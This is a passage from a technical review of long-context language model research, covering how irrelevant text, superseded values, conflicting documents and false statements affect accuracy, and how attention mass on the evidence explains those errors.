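Shortening the input did not always help. In GraphWalks, the network-tracing test, removing only irrelevant connections did not significantly change any of the four models' scores. In MRCR, where a model must reproduce one of several similar replies, Sonnet's score fell by 11 points when the conversation was shortened, even though all the replies to the repeated request remained. Arjmandi suggests that the deleted parts had provided useful context.

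### Easy and hard problems after irrelevant text

These experiments mostly test whether a model can find information. Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Positional Failures in Long-Context LLMs*, instead gave nine models a school maths problem to solve, together with up to 64,000 tokens of other maths problems and their solutions. When the problem to be solved came last, accuracy was between 86% and 100% at every length. Qwen2.5-7B scored 90% at 8,000 tokens and 94% at 64,000, so neither the length nor the other problems seem to have impaired its arithmetic.

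Some models failed when the same problem was in the middle of the input. MiMo-v2-Flash, from Xiaomi, scored 84% at 8,000 tokens, 74% at 32,000 and 8% at 64,000, while DeepSeek-V3.2's score did not drop. Among the first five models tested, 76% of the wrong answers matched the answer to a surrounding problem when the problem was in the middle, compared with 22% when it came last. The models had apparently solved the wrong problem. Longer inputs also contained more problems to confuse with the right one, so this decline is not an effect of length alone.

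Harder problems gave a different result. In *Reasoning Shift*, Rodionov, Garipov and Yakushev (2026) put a long extract from Shakespeare's plays before olympiad maths problems and graduate-level science questions. The problem came last, so it was easy to find, and nothing in the plays resembled an answer. The table gives accuracy without and with the extract.

| Model | Olympiad maths | Science questions |
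|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 74.5 → 67.8 | 85.1 → 82.1 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 72.7 → 67.0 | 84.1 → 82.6 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 73.8 → 64.0 | 78.3 → 57.6 |
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 82.8 → 80.3 | 89.6 → 89.6 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 74.8 → 70.8 | 81.6 → 78.0 |

Nine of the ten scores fell, though some of the drops are small enough to be due to chance. In repeated runs on 30 of the maths problems, two of the models lost the most points on the medium and hard ones, which may be why the school problems showed no effect.

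The models also reasoned less. On the olympiad problems, Qwen3.5-27B wrote about 16,400 tokens of reasoning when the extract came first, compared with 28,800 without it. Rodionov and colleagues found no sign that a model had misunderstood the task. In the reasoning they read, the model wrote that the plays were irrelevant and went on to the problem. Most of the missing reasoning would have come after the first candidate answer, where models normally check their work.

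To test whether the irrelevant text itself made the model less likely to check its work, researchers took nearly finished reasoning, cut the last 64 tokens and had the model continue. It stopped reasoning within the next 64 tokens in 21% of cases without irrelevant text, 26% with 128 tokens of it and 46% with 16,000. The reasoning before the cut was identical in all three conditions, so the irrelevant text must have caused the difference.

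Less checking may not explain the whole drop in accuracy. An unrelated problem earlier in the conversation shortened gpt-oss-120b's reasoning on the science questions to 4,500 tokens, and Shakespeare's plays shortened it to 3,700. Despite this small difference, the model scored 72.5% after the unrelated problem and only 57.6% after the plays.

Length matters less in tasks whose difficulty comes from repetition. In *Understanding LLM Performance Degradation in Multi-Instance Processing*, Chen, Pilehvar and Camacho-Collados (2026) asked models to process many simple items and combine the results, for example by counting the positive film reviews in a list. All 16 models could handle the items one at a time, but each succeeded in fewer than 20% of trials with 2,000 items.

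Chen and colleagues then padded each item with neutral sentences. This more than doubled the length of the input but barely changed success rates for the same number of items. The padding was easy to ignore because markers labelled it as irrelevant, and they tested it only on open and cheaper commercial models. Still, the result shows that a longer list can be harder because it requires more work, even if the extra tokens do no harm.

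### Looking up one fact or combining several

Gao and colleagues most directly compare simple lookups with questions that combine several facts. Their inputs without related passages contain only the evidence and the repeated text about grass and sky. The table shows how accuracy changed between 4,000 and 128,000 tokens. The middle column gives the average for the three question sets that need one passage, and the last column gives the result for HotpotQA, which needs several.

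| Model | One passage | Several passages |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 83.0 → 61.8 | 64.5 → 51.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 94.0 → 91.7 | 86.5 → 70.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 88.8 → 78.3 | 75.5 → 68.5 |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 96.7 → 96.3 | 88.5 → 90.0 |

Llama-3.1-8B's results fit the idea that length mainly harms reasoning, since it lost 2 points on lookups and 16.5 on questions that require combining passages. The other models' results do not fit, because the smallest model lost heavily on both tasks and the largest lost almost nothing on either.

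The largest model's accuracy on HotpotQA fell from 85% to 69% when the filler was random Wikipedia text, while its average on the single-passage questions dropped by only about one point. An equally long input of repeated text had done no harm, so the cause of the drop was the content of the Wikipedia passages, although nobody had selected them to be misleading.

Claude Opus 4.7 shows a similar contrast in Arjmandi's full-length BABILong runs. On questions that depend on one statement, it scored 100% without filler and at least 95% in texts of 32,000 tokens, but on questions that depend on two statements, its score fell from 90% to no more than 40%. Each score comes from only 20 questions, and the model had to answer almost immediately, with little room for reasoning.

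Length alone seems to do little harm to a capable model's recall, at least up to about 128,000 tokens. If such a model returns the wrong fact from a long document, a similar or contradictory statement in the document is a more likely cause than its length. Small models, and models reading inputs far longer than those they were trained on, can lose accuracy even when the rest of the text is neutral filler.

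Reasoning is more fragile. Irrelevant text can lower accuracy on hard problems even when the model easily finds the problem, but the loss ranges from nothing to about 20 points. How much of the loss comes from length is also unclear, because Rodionov and colleagues measured how long models reasoned with different amounts of text, but reported accuracy at only one length. A reasoning test with confusing facts therefore needs a comparison run with neutral prose of the same length. Otherwise, researchers may attribute errors to the confusing facts that any text would have caused.

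## Facts that contradict the evidence, replace it, or deny what the model knows

Some misleading statements, unlike confusing facts, conflict with the evidence or with the model's knowledge. For example, a new entry in a log replaces an old one, two documents answer the same question differently, or a document denies something the model learned in training. Whether a model should follow a false statement depends on whether the user wants an answer from the document or from general knowledge.

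### Old values in a stream of updates

A hospital chart may list a patient's blood pressure every ten minutes, and a nurse who asks for the current reading wants only the last one. Psychologists speak of proactive interference when older information disrupts recall of newer information, and of retroactive interference when newer information disrupts recall of older. Wang and Sun (2025), in *Unable to Forget*, turned a psychological test of proactive interference into a test for language models. The model reads a stream of keys and values, such as this one with three keys:

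fruit: fig; metal: tin; fruit: plum; gem: opal; metal: zinc; gem: ruby; fruit: pear; metal: iron; gem: jade

It must then give the latest value of each key, which here means pear, iron and jade. The other six values are superseded.

In the main experiment, the stream had 46 keys with 3 to 400 values each, so the longest streams contained 18,400 pairs. The pairs were in random order, and on average about 45 other pairs followed a key's latest value, whether the stream had 2,000 pairs or 18,000. The answers therefore stayed about equally close to the question as the stream grew, so distance cannot explain a fall in accuracy.

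Accuracy fell roughly in a straight line against the logarithm of the number of updates, so going from 10 to 20 updates per key lowered it by about as many points as going from 200 to 400. The models ranged from 0.6 billion to more than 600 billion parameters, and accuracy fell more slowly for the larger ones. At 400 updates per key, the models in the largest size group still had fairly high accuracy, while all but one of the medium-sized models had dropped to zero. The size of the context window had no significant effect on accuracy. Mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each token, often did no better than much smaller models that use all of theirs.

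The wrong answers changed as the updates accumulated. With few updates, most wrong answers were values from just before the latest update. With more updates, they came from much earlier in the stream, and at the highest update counts, models increasingly gave values that had never appeared.

The models seemed to understand the task. When Wang and Sun first asked them where the answer would be, they correctly said it would be at the end of the stream, but they were then no better at finding it. Telling the models to forget a key's earlier values raised accuracy by less than ten points at 100 updates per key, and many of the remaining errors were values from just before the instruction. Adding a fake exchange in which the model had already answered a question about the earlier updates helped much more. With this exchange, Gemini 2.0 Flash did as well at 150 updates per key as it did at 30 to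 45 without it.

In three of four comparisons, the version of a model that writes out its reasoning did no better than the ordinary version. Reasoning models often ran out of output tokens at around 100 updates.

### Old values or a longer text

In the main experiment, adding old values also lengthens the text. To separate these effects, Wang and Sun ran two experiments where every key had 125 values, or 350 in a second version. In one, they raised the number of keys from 1 to 46 and asked about all of them, so the text grew. In the other, the stream always had 46 keys, and they changed only how many keys they asked about.

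The two experiments gave nearly the same results. In the fixed-length experiment, Llama 4 Maverick scored almost 100% when it had to report two keys and less than 5% when it had to report all 46. Wang and Sun conclude that interference limits accuracy independently of length.

The number of answers the model had to give changed, but the number of old values per key stayed the same and so cannot explain that drop. Length cannot explain it either. The near-perfect score on two keys shows that a model with little else to track can still answer correctly despite more than a hundred old values per key.

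Comparing the two experiments gives better evidence about length. A model that had to report two keys was about as accurate after reading 5,750 pairs as after reading 250, although the extra 5,500 pairs were updates to other keys in the same format as the evidence. Liu likewise found that secret codes belonging to other nouns did little harm. This suggests that old values of the requested keys, more than length, caused the decline in the main experiment, where the model always had to report 46 keys. A direct test would keep the length and the question fixed and replace some of the old values with updates to keys that the question leaves out.

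Wang and Sun also made each value longer by joining several words. Accuracy fell below 40% for every model at ten words and below 5% for most at forty. They attribute the drop to the same limited resistance to interference, but the models also had to copy each value exactly. A model that copied each word correctly 95% of the time would reproduce 60% of ten-word values and 13% of forty-word values, even with no old values to confuse it.

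### First values and latest values

Chattaraj and Raj (2026), in *LLMs Remember First, Forget Last*, used similar streams to compare the two kinds of interference in 39 models. Each of 46 keys appeared between 3 and 300 times. The model had to give either the first or the latest value of every key from the same stream.

When each key appeared three times, average accuracy was about 94% for both first and latest values. At 300 appearances, it was 25% for first values and 3% for latest values. All 39 models did better on first values over the whole range, so old values disrupted recall of new ones more than the reverse.

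The gap varied widely. Chattaraj and Raj score each model by the area under its accuracy curve, which has a maximum of about 188. Dividing a score by that maximum gives the model's average accuracy over the range, with equal weight for each tenfold increase in updates.

| Model | First values | Latest values |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 95% | 91% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 87% | 66% |
| GPT-5 | 99% | 53% |
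| o1 | 99% | 12% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 68% | 30% |

These figures are only a rough guide to individual models. GPT-5 and o1 have the same score for first values, although at 300 appearances GPT-5's accuracy was 38% and o1's was 100%. Five models from three companies also share a score of 162.5, which is unlikely by chance with freshly drawn streams.

The layout of the stream may also have made first values easier to find. Each stream began with one pair for each of the 46 keys, so all the first values were together. The latest values were mixed with old ones, and a model would usually have to search about the last 200 pairs to find all 46. A fairer comparison would also end the stream with one pair for each key.

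Averages can also hide how a model fails. With 200 or more appearances per key, accuracy on latest values was above 85% in some runs and below 5% in others, so an average of 45% might not match the accuracy of any single run. Accuracy on first values varied much less from run to run.

Chattaraj and Raj disagree with Wang and Sun on two points. They found that model size predicted accuracy on first values but not on latest values. However, they had to guess the sizes of many commercial models, and they list GPT-5, GPT-5 mini and GPT-5 nano at the same 2.5 trillion parameters. Those three models scored 99, 109 and 21 on latest values. GPT-4.1 nano also scored far below the other two GPT-4.1 models, although all three are listed at the same size. If the nano models are much smaller than the others, size may matter more for latest values than the analysis suggests.

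They also found that when the model got a latest value wrong, it gave another value of the right key in 56% of cases, no value in 43%, and an invented value in only 0.2%. Chattaraj and Raj left out runs in which they could extract answers for fewer than half of the keys, which may explain part of the difference. Those runs may have included the complete breakdowns in which Wang and Sun saw the most invented values.

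Chattaraj and Raj report that the model gave no sign of uncertainty in more than 97% of wrong retrievals, though they seem to count only explicit refusals as a sign. In about 45% of the errors on the two questions, the model gave no value for the key, and a user who had asked for 46 values could notice that one was missing. Most of the other errors are harder to spot, because the model gave a value that the key did have, but at a different point in the stream.

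The newest models in these two studies date from 2025. Later models may do much better, since GPT-6 Astra scores almost perfectly on MRCR, which also depends on keeping similar items in order. But MRCR has at most eight competing items, and these streams had up to 400.

### Documents that disagree

The latest entry in a log takes precedence over earlier ones, but two articles that contradict each other usually come with no such rule. *Large Language Models in Resolving Contextual Knowledge Conflicts* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) presents ContextConflict, a set of 5,781 samples with six types of conflict.

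| Type | How the passages differ | What the model should do |
|---|---|---|
| Misinformation | Some make false claims | Give the true answer |
| Inferential | They support different conclusions | Work out which conclusion holds, if any |
| Temporal | They are true at different times | Give the answer for the date in the question |
| Ambiguity | They describe different people or things with the same name | Cover each one |
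| Perspective | They take opposing views | Present each view |
| Granularity | They give compatible answers in different detail | Combine them |

The first three types have a single expected answer. The table shows the percentage of correct answers for five of the seven models.

| Model | Misinformation | Inferential | Temporal |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 61.5 | 43.6 | 68.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 54.6 | 44.3 | 61.9 |
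| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 38.6 | 42.4 | 65.7 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 46.0 | 38.4 | 49.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 27.5 | 24.8 | 19.5 |

The temporal scores are the clearest sign of misreading, because dates in the text determine the answer. In one example, the question is which university a researcher attended in 2030. One passage places him at Cleveland State University in the early 2000s. Another, dated December 2038, describes his 14 years at Macquarie University, which include 2030, so the answer is Macquarie.

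The misinformation scores are harder to interpret. One question asks whether a drug reduces lung scarring in mice. One true passage reports that it does, and two invented passages in the same scientific style report the opposite. Nothing in the text shows which to believe, and the question allows only a yes or no, so the score partly reflects prior knowledge and luck.

For the other three types, Yang and colleagues asked for a short summary and measured how much each passage contributed to it. They used Shapley values, a method from game theory for dividing credit among contributors. A separate small model calculated how likely the summary was with each possible combination of passages, and a passage received credit if it made the summary more likely. Two people's ratings agreed only moderately with this measure, about as well as they agreed with each other.

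The first passage received the most credit. The table shows its share for Llama-3.1-8B before and after the researchers shuffled the passages. The equal share is approximate because it is based on the average number of passages.

| Type | Passages, on average | Equal share | First passage | First passage, shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ambiguity | 2.9 | 34% | 69% | 59% |
| Granularity | 5.4 | 19% | 38% | 35% |
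| Perspective | 4.5 | 22% | 35% | 47% |

Shuffling often put a different passage first, but the first passage still contributed most, so its advantage must come largely from its position, not its content. All seven models favoured earlier passages to some degree. Yang and colleagues measured this only in summaries, so the result does not show how often a wrong answer to a factual question came from the first passage.

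A model that notices a contradiction can at least warn the user. Gokul, Tenneti and Nakkiran (2025), in *Contradiction Detection in RAG Systems*, tested this ability in four older models from the Claude 3 and Llama 3 families. They started with sets of Wikipedia documents and used Claude 3 Sonnet to add contradictions to 1,167 of 1,867 samples. Some contradictions were within one document, some were between two, and some arose only when a third document made two others incompatible. For example, one document may say that a family takes a tropical holiday every winter and another that the family skis every winter. Both can be true unless a third document says the family takes only one holiday a year.

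The models missed many contradictions but seldom reported one that was not there. Claude 3 Sonnet did best when asked to think step by step. When it reported a contradiction, it was right 95% of the time, but it found only 57% of the contradictions. Its overall accuracy was 71%. Always answering "yes" would have scored 62.5%, more than six of the eight combinations of model and prompt. Step-by-step thinking helped both Claude models but reduced the share of contradictions that Llama-3.3-70B found from 54% to 20%.

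Contradictions between two documents were the easiest to find. Llama-3.3-70B detected 89% of them, but no model found more than 46% of the contradictions within a single document. Faulty test items may explain some of the misses. Two human annotators found a contradiction in only 17 of the 40 three-document samples they checked, although all 40 were supposed to contain one. They also missed 16 of 100 simpler contradictions, which Gokul and colleagues confirmed were real.

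### False statements about things the model knows

A false statement can also mislead a model when no other document contradicts it. *MISLEADQA* (Wang, Chu and colleagues, 2026) compares false statements with true ones that do not apply to the question. A typical question asks for California's minimum wage on January 1, 2015. The true but inapplicable statement gives the correct wage for a year later, and the false statement gives the same figure as the 2015 wage, so both point to the same wrong answer. The inapplicable statement is a confusing fact, and the false one becomes a rival value when the input also contains the evidence.

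The set has 959 multiple-choice questions, each with an option for insufficient information. Six open models with 8 to 32 billion parameters answered them. Wang and colleagues counted only the questions that a model got right without any text, so that a switch to the wrong answer would show the effect of the statement.

| Statements in the input | Switched to the wrong answer |
|---|---|
| False | 75.4% |
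| True but inapplicable | 29.3% |
| Correct, then false | 3.9% |
| False, then correct | 38.1% |
| Correct, then inapplicable | 0.5% |
| Inapplicable, then correct | 1.4% |

OLMo-2-13B accounts for much of the 29.3%. It switched in 73% of cases, while the other five models averaged 21%. The kind of mismatch also mattered. Facts about a different person or thing with the same name misled the models 74% of the time, while facts about a different place misled them 8% of the time in one group of questions. The questions in these groups came from different sources, so their wording may explain part of the gap.

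Both rates are probably too high because of how the questions were selected. With five options, a model gets some questions right by luck, and a lucky guess is easy to overturn. On a sample of 200 questions, Wang and colleagues rearranged the options and kept only the questions that a model answered correctly in all three arrangements. The rate for false statements fell from 71% to 55%, and the rate for inapplicable ones from 28% to 18%.

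In a separate test, models recognized in only 62% of cases that an inapplicable statement did not apply, although every statement named its date, place or subject. When they judged the statement correctly, they still chose the wrong answer on 20% of the questions.

When the input also contained the correct statement, however, the inapplicable one did almost no harm. Even fairly small models could tell a confusing fact from the evidence when the input contained just those two sentences, though the task was easier because they already knew the answers and chose from a list. The small effect here suggests that the larger losses in LV-Eval and *Context Rot* depend on more than the presence of one confusing fact, such as surrounding text, closer wording or questions the model cannot answer from memory.

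Whether the answers counted in the 75.4% are errors depends on what the user wants. A company that gives a model its own price list wants the model to follow the list, even if it differs from prices the model saw in training. Wang and colleagues also told the models to answer only from applicable text, without correcting it from outside knowledge. Under that instruction, when a false statement appears on its own, the expected reply is the false answer, and the models gave it 69% of the time.

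*The Bottleneck Is Retrieval, Not Reading* (Banerjee, Aijaz and colleagues, 2026) instead counts accepting a false statement in the input as correct. Its test is adapted from NoLiMa, a needle test in which the question shares few words with the evidence, and inserts two sentences into book text of 10,000 to a million characters. One sentence states, for example, that Stuart is vegan. The other describes a dish, and the model has to name the person who cannot eat it and cite both sentences. The description of the dish is true in the ordinary version (brandade contains salted cod) and false in the counterfactual version (falafel contains minced lamb), where the model should answer as if it were true.

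Accuracy was generally lower in the counterfactual version, but the size of the drop varied. GLM-5.2 fell from 79% to 72% and GPT-OSS-120B from 28% to 8%. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Flash still usually gave the right answer but more often failed to cite both sentences.

The counterfactual version could be harder because models reject the false sentence, or simply because they have to find two sentences instead of one. A model that knows what brandade contains can answer the ordinary question from the sentence about Stuart alone, but no model can answer the falafel question without also finding the sentence about the food. In the ordinary version, Claude Sonnet 4.5 cited the sentence about the person in 65% of cases and the one about the food in only 21%. GPT-4o's figures were 71% and 21%. These models may often have relied on memory for the second step. Testing them with an invented dish would separate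 the two explanations, because they couldn't know its ingredients from memory and the sentence about it wouldn't contradict anything they knew.

### The advantage of coming first

Three of these studies found an advantage for whatever came first, but they measured different things.

| Study | Competing statements | Place of the question | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chattaraj and Raj | Up to 300 values for each key | After the text | First values were easier to recall than latest ones |
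| Yang and colleagues | A few passages | After the text | The first passage contributed most to summaries |
| Wang and colleagues | Two statements | Before the text | A false statement misled more often when it came first |

Wang and colleagues point out that the first statement in their prompt was also the closest to the question, so closeness could explain their result. Closeness cannot explain the other two results, because there the question came at the end, farthest from the first item. A general preference for what comes first would fit all three, but the models and tasks differ too much to rule out separate causes.

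Models do not always favor early facts. Wang and Sun found that when there were few updates, most wrong answers were values from just before the latest one, late in the stream. Claude Opus 4.5 recalled the latest values almost as well as the first ones. Gokul and colleagues varied the distance between contradictory documents but did not compare early and late positions. Claude 3 Sonnet detected contradictions 19 points more often when the documents were far apart and it did not think step by step, but step-by-step thinking almost eliminated the difference.

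Most of these inputs are short. The statements in MISLEADQA are single sentences, and ContextConflict averages between two and six passages per question. The update streams are much longer, but the number of old values grows with their length. Banerjee and colleagues used very long texts, but their false sentence was part of the evidence, and no correct statement in the text contradicted it.

None of the studies placed one correct and one false statement in a long document and then varied only the amount of neutral filler. It is therefore unknown whether models would still choose the false statement 38% of the time if it were at the start of a 100,000-token file and the correct one were near the end. Filler could make the contradiction harder to notice, or weaken the advantage of the first statement by leaving the correct one much closer to the question than the false one.

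## How attention explains the errors

Language models use attention, a calculation that sets how much each earlier token contributes to the next one. These contributions always add up to the same total, so when other text gets more weight, the evidence can get less. This helps explain why longer inputs seem to hurt performance in some tests but not in others. It explains less well why models sometimes find the evidence and still answer wrongly.

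### From scores to attention mass

Small units called attention heads carry out the calculation. Llama-3.2-3B, a small Meta model, has 672 of them across 28 layers. Each head gives every earlier token a score by multiplying two lists of numbers, a query computed from the current position and a key computed from the earlier token. The score is higher when the query and key match more closely.

A function called softmax then turns the scores into weights. It raises the number e, about 2.718, to the power of each score and divides each result by the sum of all of them:

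weight of a token = e^(its score) / sum of e^(score) over all tokens.

The weights add up to 1, and the head passes on a weighted average of the information in the tokens. The total weight on a stretch of text is called its attention mass.

Suppose a head gives a score of 8 to "cartographer" in the sentence about Ilse Marten, 6 to "surgeon" in the sentence about Ilse Brandt, and 0 to one word of the jam recipe. The exponentials are about 2,981, 403 and 1, so "cartographer" gets 88% of the attention, "surgeon" gets 12%, and the recipe word gets almost none. With a hundred such recipe words, "cartographer" still gets 86%. If "surgeon" also scored 8, "cartographer" would get about 50%. A single word with a similar score can therefore take more attention than a page of unrelated text.

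Only the differences between scores matter. Adding the same number to every score leaves the weights unchanged.

### How much attention the evidence keeps

Gao and colleagues used softmax to explain why the first related passages in an input did most of the damage. Suppose the evidence is *G* tokens long and each of its tokens scores *s*. The input also contains *w* tokens of weak text, such as the repeated sentences about grass and sky, which score Δe lower. Another *h* tokens belong to related passages, which score only Δh lower. The attention mass on the evidence is

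*G*·e^(*s*) / (*G*·e^(*s*) + *w*·e^(*s* − Δe) + *h*·e^(*s* − Δh)).

Dividing the top and bottom by *G*·e^(*s*) gives

attention mass = 1 / (1 + *W*·e^(−Δe) + *H*·e^(−Δh)),

where *W* = *w*/*G* and *H* = *h*/*G* are the amounts of weak and related text, measured in multiples of the evidence's length. The question and the instructions would add a small further term.

The formula in the paper omits the division of token counts by *G*. For evidence of 125 tokens, this overstates the competition by a factor of 125. With 125,000 tokens of weak text and a gap of 8, the printed formula gives the evidence about 2% of the attention, while the corrected one gives it 75%. The omission does not affect the argument about the steep early decline, because that argument depends on how much more attention a related passage draws than a weak one.

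With Δe = 8 and Δh = 2.5, which are close to the gaps Gao and colleagues measured, one related passage draws as much attention as about 245 weak passages of the same length. In an input 1,000 times as long as the evidence, replacing the first tenth of the weak text with related passages lowers the attention mass on the evidence from 0.75 to 0.11. Replacing the rest as well lowers it only to 0.01.

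In an input 30 times as long as the evidence, the same two steps lower it from 0.99 to 0.80 and then to 0.29, so most of the decline comes in the second step. This agrees with the accuracy results, where the early drop was often small or absent in the shortest inputs.

The formula also shows how a test's design can determine the measured effect of length. The table gives the attention mass on the evidence for the same two gaps.

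| Amount of other text | Weak text only | Ten related passages | 10% related passages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 125 times the evidence | 0.96 | 0.54 | 0.48 |
| 1,000 times the evidence | 0.75 | 0.46 | 0.11 |

If the evidence is 125 tokens long, the rows correspond to inputs of about 16,000 and 125,000 tokens. When the number of related passages is fixed, the evidence loses little attention as the input grows, so length appears to do little harm. The evidence loses more than three-quarters of its attention when related passages make up a fixed share of the input, because the longer input contains 100 of them and the shorter one only 12.5.

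The formula gives an attention mass of about 0.11 for both of the inputs compared earlier, 16,000 tokens with 80% related passages and 128,000 tokens with 10%. This fits Gao and colleagues' results for Qwen3-Next-80B, which lost about the same accuracy in both, but not for Qwen2.5-7B, which lost far more in the longer one. For Qwen2.5-7B, length must also have changed the attention scores or affected something other than attention on the evidence.

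The formula also simplifies by giving every token in a group the same score. Attention grows exponentially with score, so one token that scores far above its passage's average can draw more attention than the rest of the passage combined.

### The strongest of many competitors

Ghaffari and colleagues proved a theorem about such exceptional competitors. If scores vary at random, the highest of a thousand will usually be higher than the highest of ten. The evidence can therefore score far above the average competitor and still score below the highest one.

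The theorem describes a single attention step with one piece of evidence and *N* competitors. It assumes the following:

- The evidence never scores above some limit γ, however long the input is.
- The competitors' scores are independent and follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation σ.
- If the evidence's attention mass falls below a threshold ρ, the model is right no more often than a base rate *a*, such as the rate for guessing.

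With standard softmax, a single competitor that scores at least *b* = γ + ln((1 − ρ)/ρ) is enough to push the evidence down to the threshold. The probability that one competitor stays below *b* is Φ(*b*/σ), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The probability that all *N* do is that number to the power *N*, so

accuracy ≤ *a* + (1 − *a*) × Φ(*b*/σ)^*N*.

The table shows this upper limit when *b* is three standard deviations and the base rate is zero. The last column gives the value of *b* that would keep the limit at 87%.

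| Competitors | Highest possible accuracy | *b* needed for 87% |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 87% | 3.0 standard deviations |
| 1,000 | 26% | 3.6 standard deviations |
| 10,000 | about 0% | 4.2 standard deviations |

If the evidence's lead over the average competitor stays fixed, accuracy eventually falls to the base rate as the number of competitors, *N*, grows. To prevent this, the lead must grow roughly like σ√(2 ln *N*). With a hundred times as many competitors, the lead needs to be only 1.2 standard deviations larger, so a modest improvement in a model's ability to recognize the evidence could offset a large increase in length.

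The theorem's assumptions may limit how far it applies to real models. A model has hundreds of heads in successive layers, and a later head may recover what an earlier one missed. The score limit also assumes that the model cannot score the evidence higher when the input is longer. *N* is the number of effective competitors, meaning those with a realistic chance of scoring near the evidence. A thousand copies of one sentence about grass add few new chances of a high score, while a thousand records in the same format as the evidence may add many. The theorem gives no way to count effective competitors in a real document, so it cannot predict the length at which a particular model will fail.

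Ghaffari and colleagues tested the assumptions about the scores on Gemma-3-4B and Llama-3-8B, with 20, 50 and 100 sentences of unrelated text around the evidence. They used the logarithm of each sentence's attention mass as its score. In both models, extreme scores were more common than in a normal distribution. At 100 sentences, the scores were also not independent, and attention depended on a sentence's position as well as its content. Gemma still found the code in all 30 trials.

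The paper compares the highest scores, measured in standard deviations, with √(2 ln *N*). The last column below adds the average maximum of *N* independent normal scores, a standard statistical result.

| Sentences | Gemma-3-4B | Llama-3-8B | √(2 ln *N*) | Independent normal scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 2.31 | 2.29 | 2.45 | 1.87 |
| 50 | 4.18 | 2.63 | 2.80 | 2.25 |
| 100 | 3.02 | 2.96 | 3.04 | 2.51 |

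Ghaffari and colleagues regard the closeness to √(2 ln *N*) as partial support for the theorem. But that expression is accurate only for very large *N* and is too high at these sizes. The observed maxima were between 17% and 86% above what independent normal scores would produce. The strongest competitor in Llama got stronger as sentences were added, as the theorem predicts, but three values of *N* are too few to confirm the rate.

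### Measuring attention on the evidence

*Retrieval Head Mechanistically Explains Long-Context Factuality* (2024) describes a small group of attention heads, called retrieval heads, that find facts in the input. Most heads do other work, so an average over all of them would reveal little about how a model finds a fact. The researchers identified retrieval heads with a needle test, in which a head scores highly if it attends to the needle's words while the model copies them into its answer. Versions of a model with extra training on long texts or conversations used the same retrieval heads as the original.

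This method can miss heads that find a relevant passage when the answer paraphrases it. *Query-Focused Retrieval Heads Improve Long-Context Reasoning and Re-ranking* (2025) instead ranks heads by how much the words of the question attend to the evidence.

Gao and colleagues adapted that second method to use the scores before softmax, because many attention weights in inputs of 128,000 tokens were too small for the computer to store accurately. This is a questionable way to choose heads, since a head can give high scores to everything without favouring the evidence, but the heads they chose did favour it. In Llama-3.1-8B, the repeated text scored about 7 to 10 below the evidence, while related passages scored only 2 to 3 below.

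The average difference between the two gaps was 5.83, so a token in a related passage drew about 340 times as much attention as a token of repeated text. In Llama-3.2-1B the difference was 6.52, or a factor of about 680. Gao and colleagues measured the gaps on different questions from the ones they used to choose the heads, which guards against picking heads that looked good by chance.

The difference in score between the related passages and the repeated filler shrank from 8.0 when 1% of the passages were related to 4.1 when 90% were. Gao and colleagues argue that this strengthens the early drop, because the first related passages have the greatest advantage over the filler. But the attention mass on the evidence depends mainly on how close the related passages' scores come to the evidence's score, and that gap changed by only about one point. Most of the change must have come from the filler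 scoring higher when little of it was left, so it would barely affect the attention mass on the evidence.

Liu compared attention with errors trial by trial in five small models. For each model, Liu chose the eight heads that attended most to the evidence in a short text, then measured how much attention those heads gave the evidence in longer texts. Across 126,473 trials, the logarithm of attention mass explained 35% to 58% of the trial-to-trial variance in loss, while the logarithm of length explained 2% to 8%.

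The comparison favours attention partly because these texts ranged only from 512 to 2,048 tokens, and a factor that varies little cannot explain much. Length did no better between 8,000 and 32,000 tokens, but that is also only a fourfold range. In those longer texts, length explained 2% to 3% for two of the models, and attention explained about a third. For SmolLM2-1.7B, in texts up to its limit of 8,000 tokens, length explained 18% and attention 45%.

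Second, most of the loss came from texts with rival codes, where even a perfect reader would have to guess. Such a reader would also divide its attention among the codes, so low attention on the correct code would occur with a high loss even if nothing was misread. In texts without rival codes, attention explained only 2% to 10% of the variance, although the losses there were so small that there was little to explain.

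In Qwen2.5-1.5B, the loss stayed near zero until the attention mass on the evidence fell to about 0.35, then rose steeply. This may be because later layers can make up for a moderate drop in attention but not a large one. On average, halving the attention mass cut the probability of the right answer to about a fifth.

A threshold could also explain why Hong and colleagues found that four distractors did more harm in longer inputs. Suppose the gaps are the same as before and a model fails when the attention mass on the evidence drops below 0.65.

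| Amount of other text | Without distractors | With four distractors |
|---|---|---|
| 125 times the evidence | 0.96 | 0.73 |
| 1,000 times the evidence | 0.75 | 0.60 |

Attention to the evidence falls below the threshold only in the longer input with distractors. The four distractors reduce that attention less than they do in the shorter input, but the filler has already brought it close to the threshold. Hong and colleagues did not measure attention, so this remains a possible explanation of their result.

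### Ten thousand documents

In *Can Language Models Actually Retrieve In-Context?*, Gollapudi, Gupta and colleagues (2026) measured attention in much longer inputs. They trained a small model, based on Qwen3-0.6B, to read a collection of documents and give the four-digit code of the one that answers a question. They trained it on 256 documents at a time and tested it on between 500 and 10,000. The largest collection of web passages had about 950,000 tokens.

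The table shows layer 19 of the model's 28 layers, where the model settles on the first digit of the code. The third column compares the size of the right document's contribution with that of the layer's whole attention output.

| Documents | Attention mass on the right one | Its part of the output | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.82 | 0.91 | 95.8% |
| 1,000 | 0.48 | 0.74 | 75.2% |
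| 2,500 | 0.10 | 0.19 | 43.8% |
| 5,000 | 0.018 | 0.06 | 18.8% |
| 10,000 | 0.002 | 0.01 | 0.2% |

The layer's total output shrank by only about a third. Information from other documents had replaced information from the right one, so later layers received a signal of similar strength but with the wrong content. The model's answers still varied from question to question, which suggests that it was picking wrong documents rather than falling back on a single default code.

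A variant with sharper attention kept an attention mass of 0.019 on the evidence at 10,000 documents and answered correctly about 17% of the time. The original model was about as accurate at 5,000 documents, where its attention mass was almost the same. This also suggests that attention on the evidence predicts accuracy better than length does.

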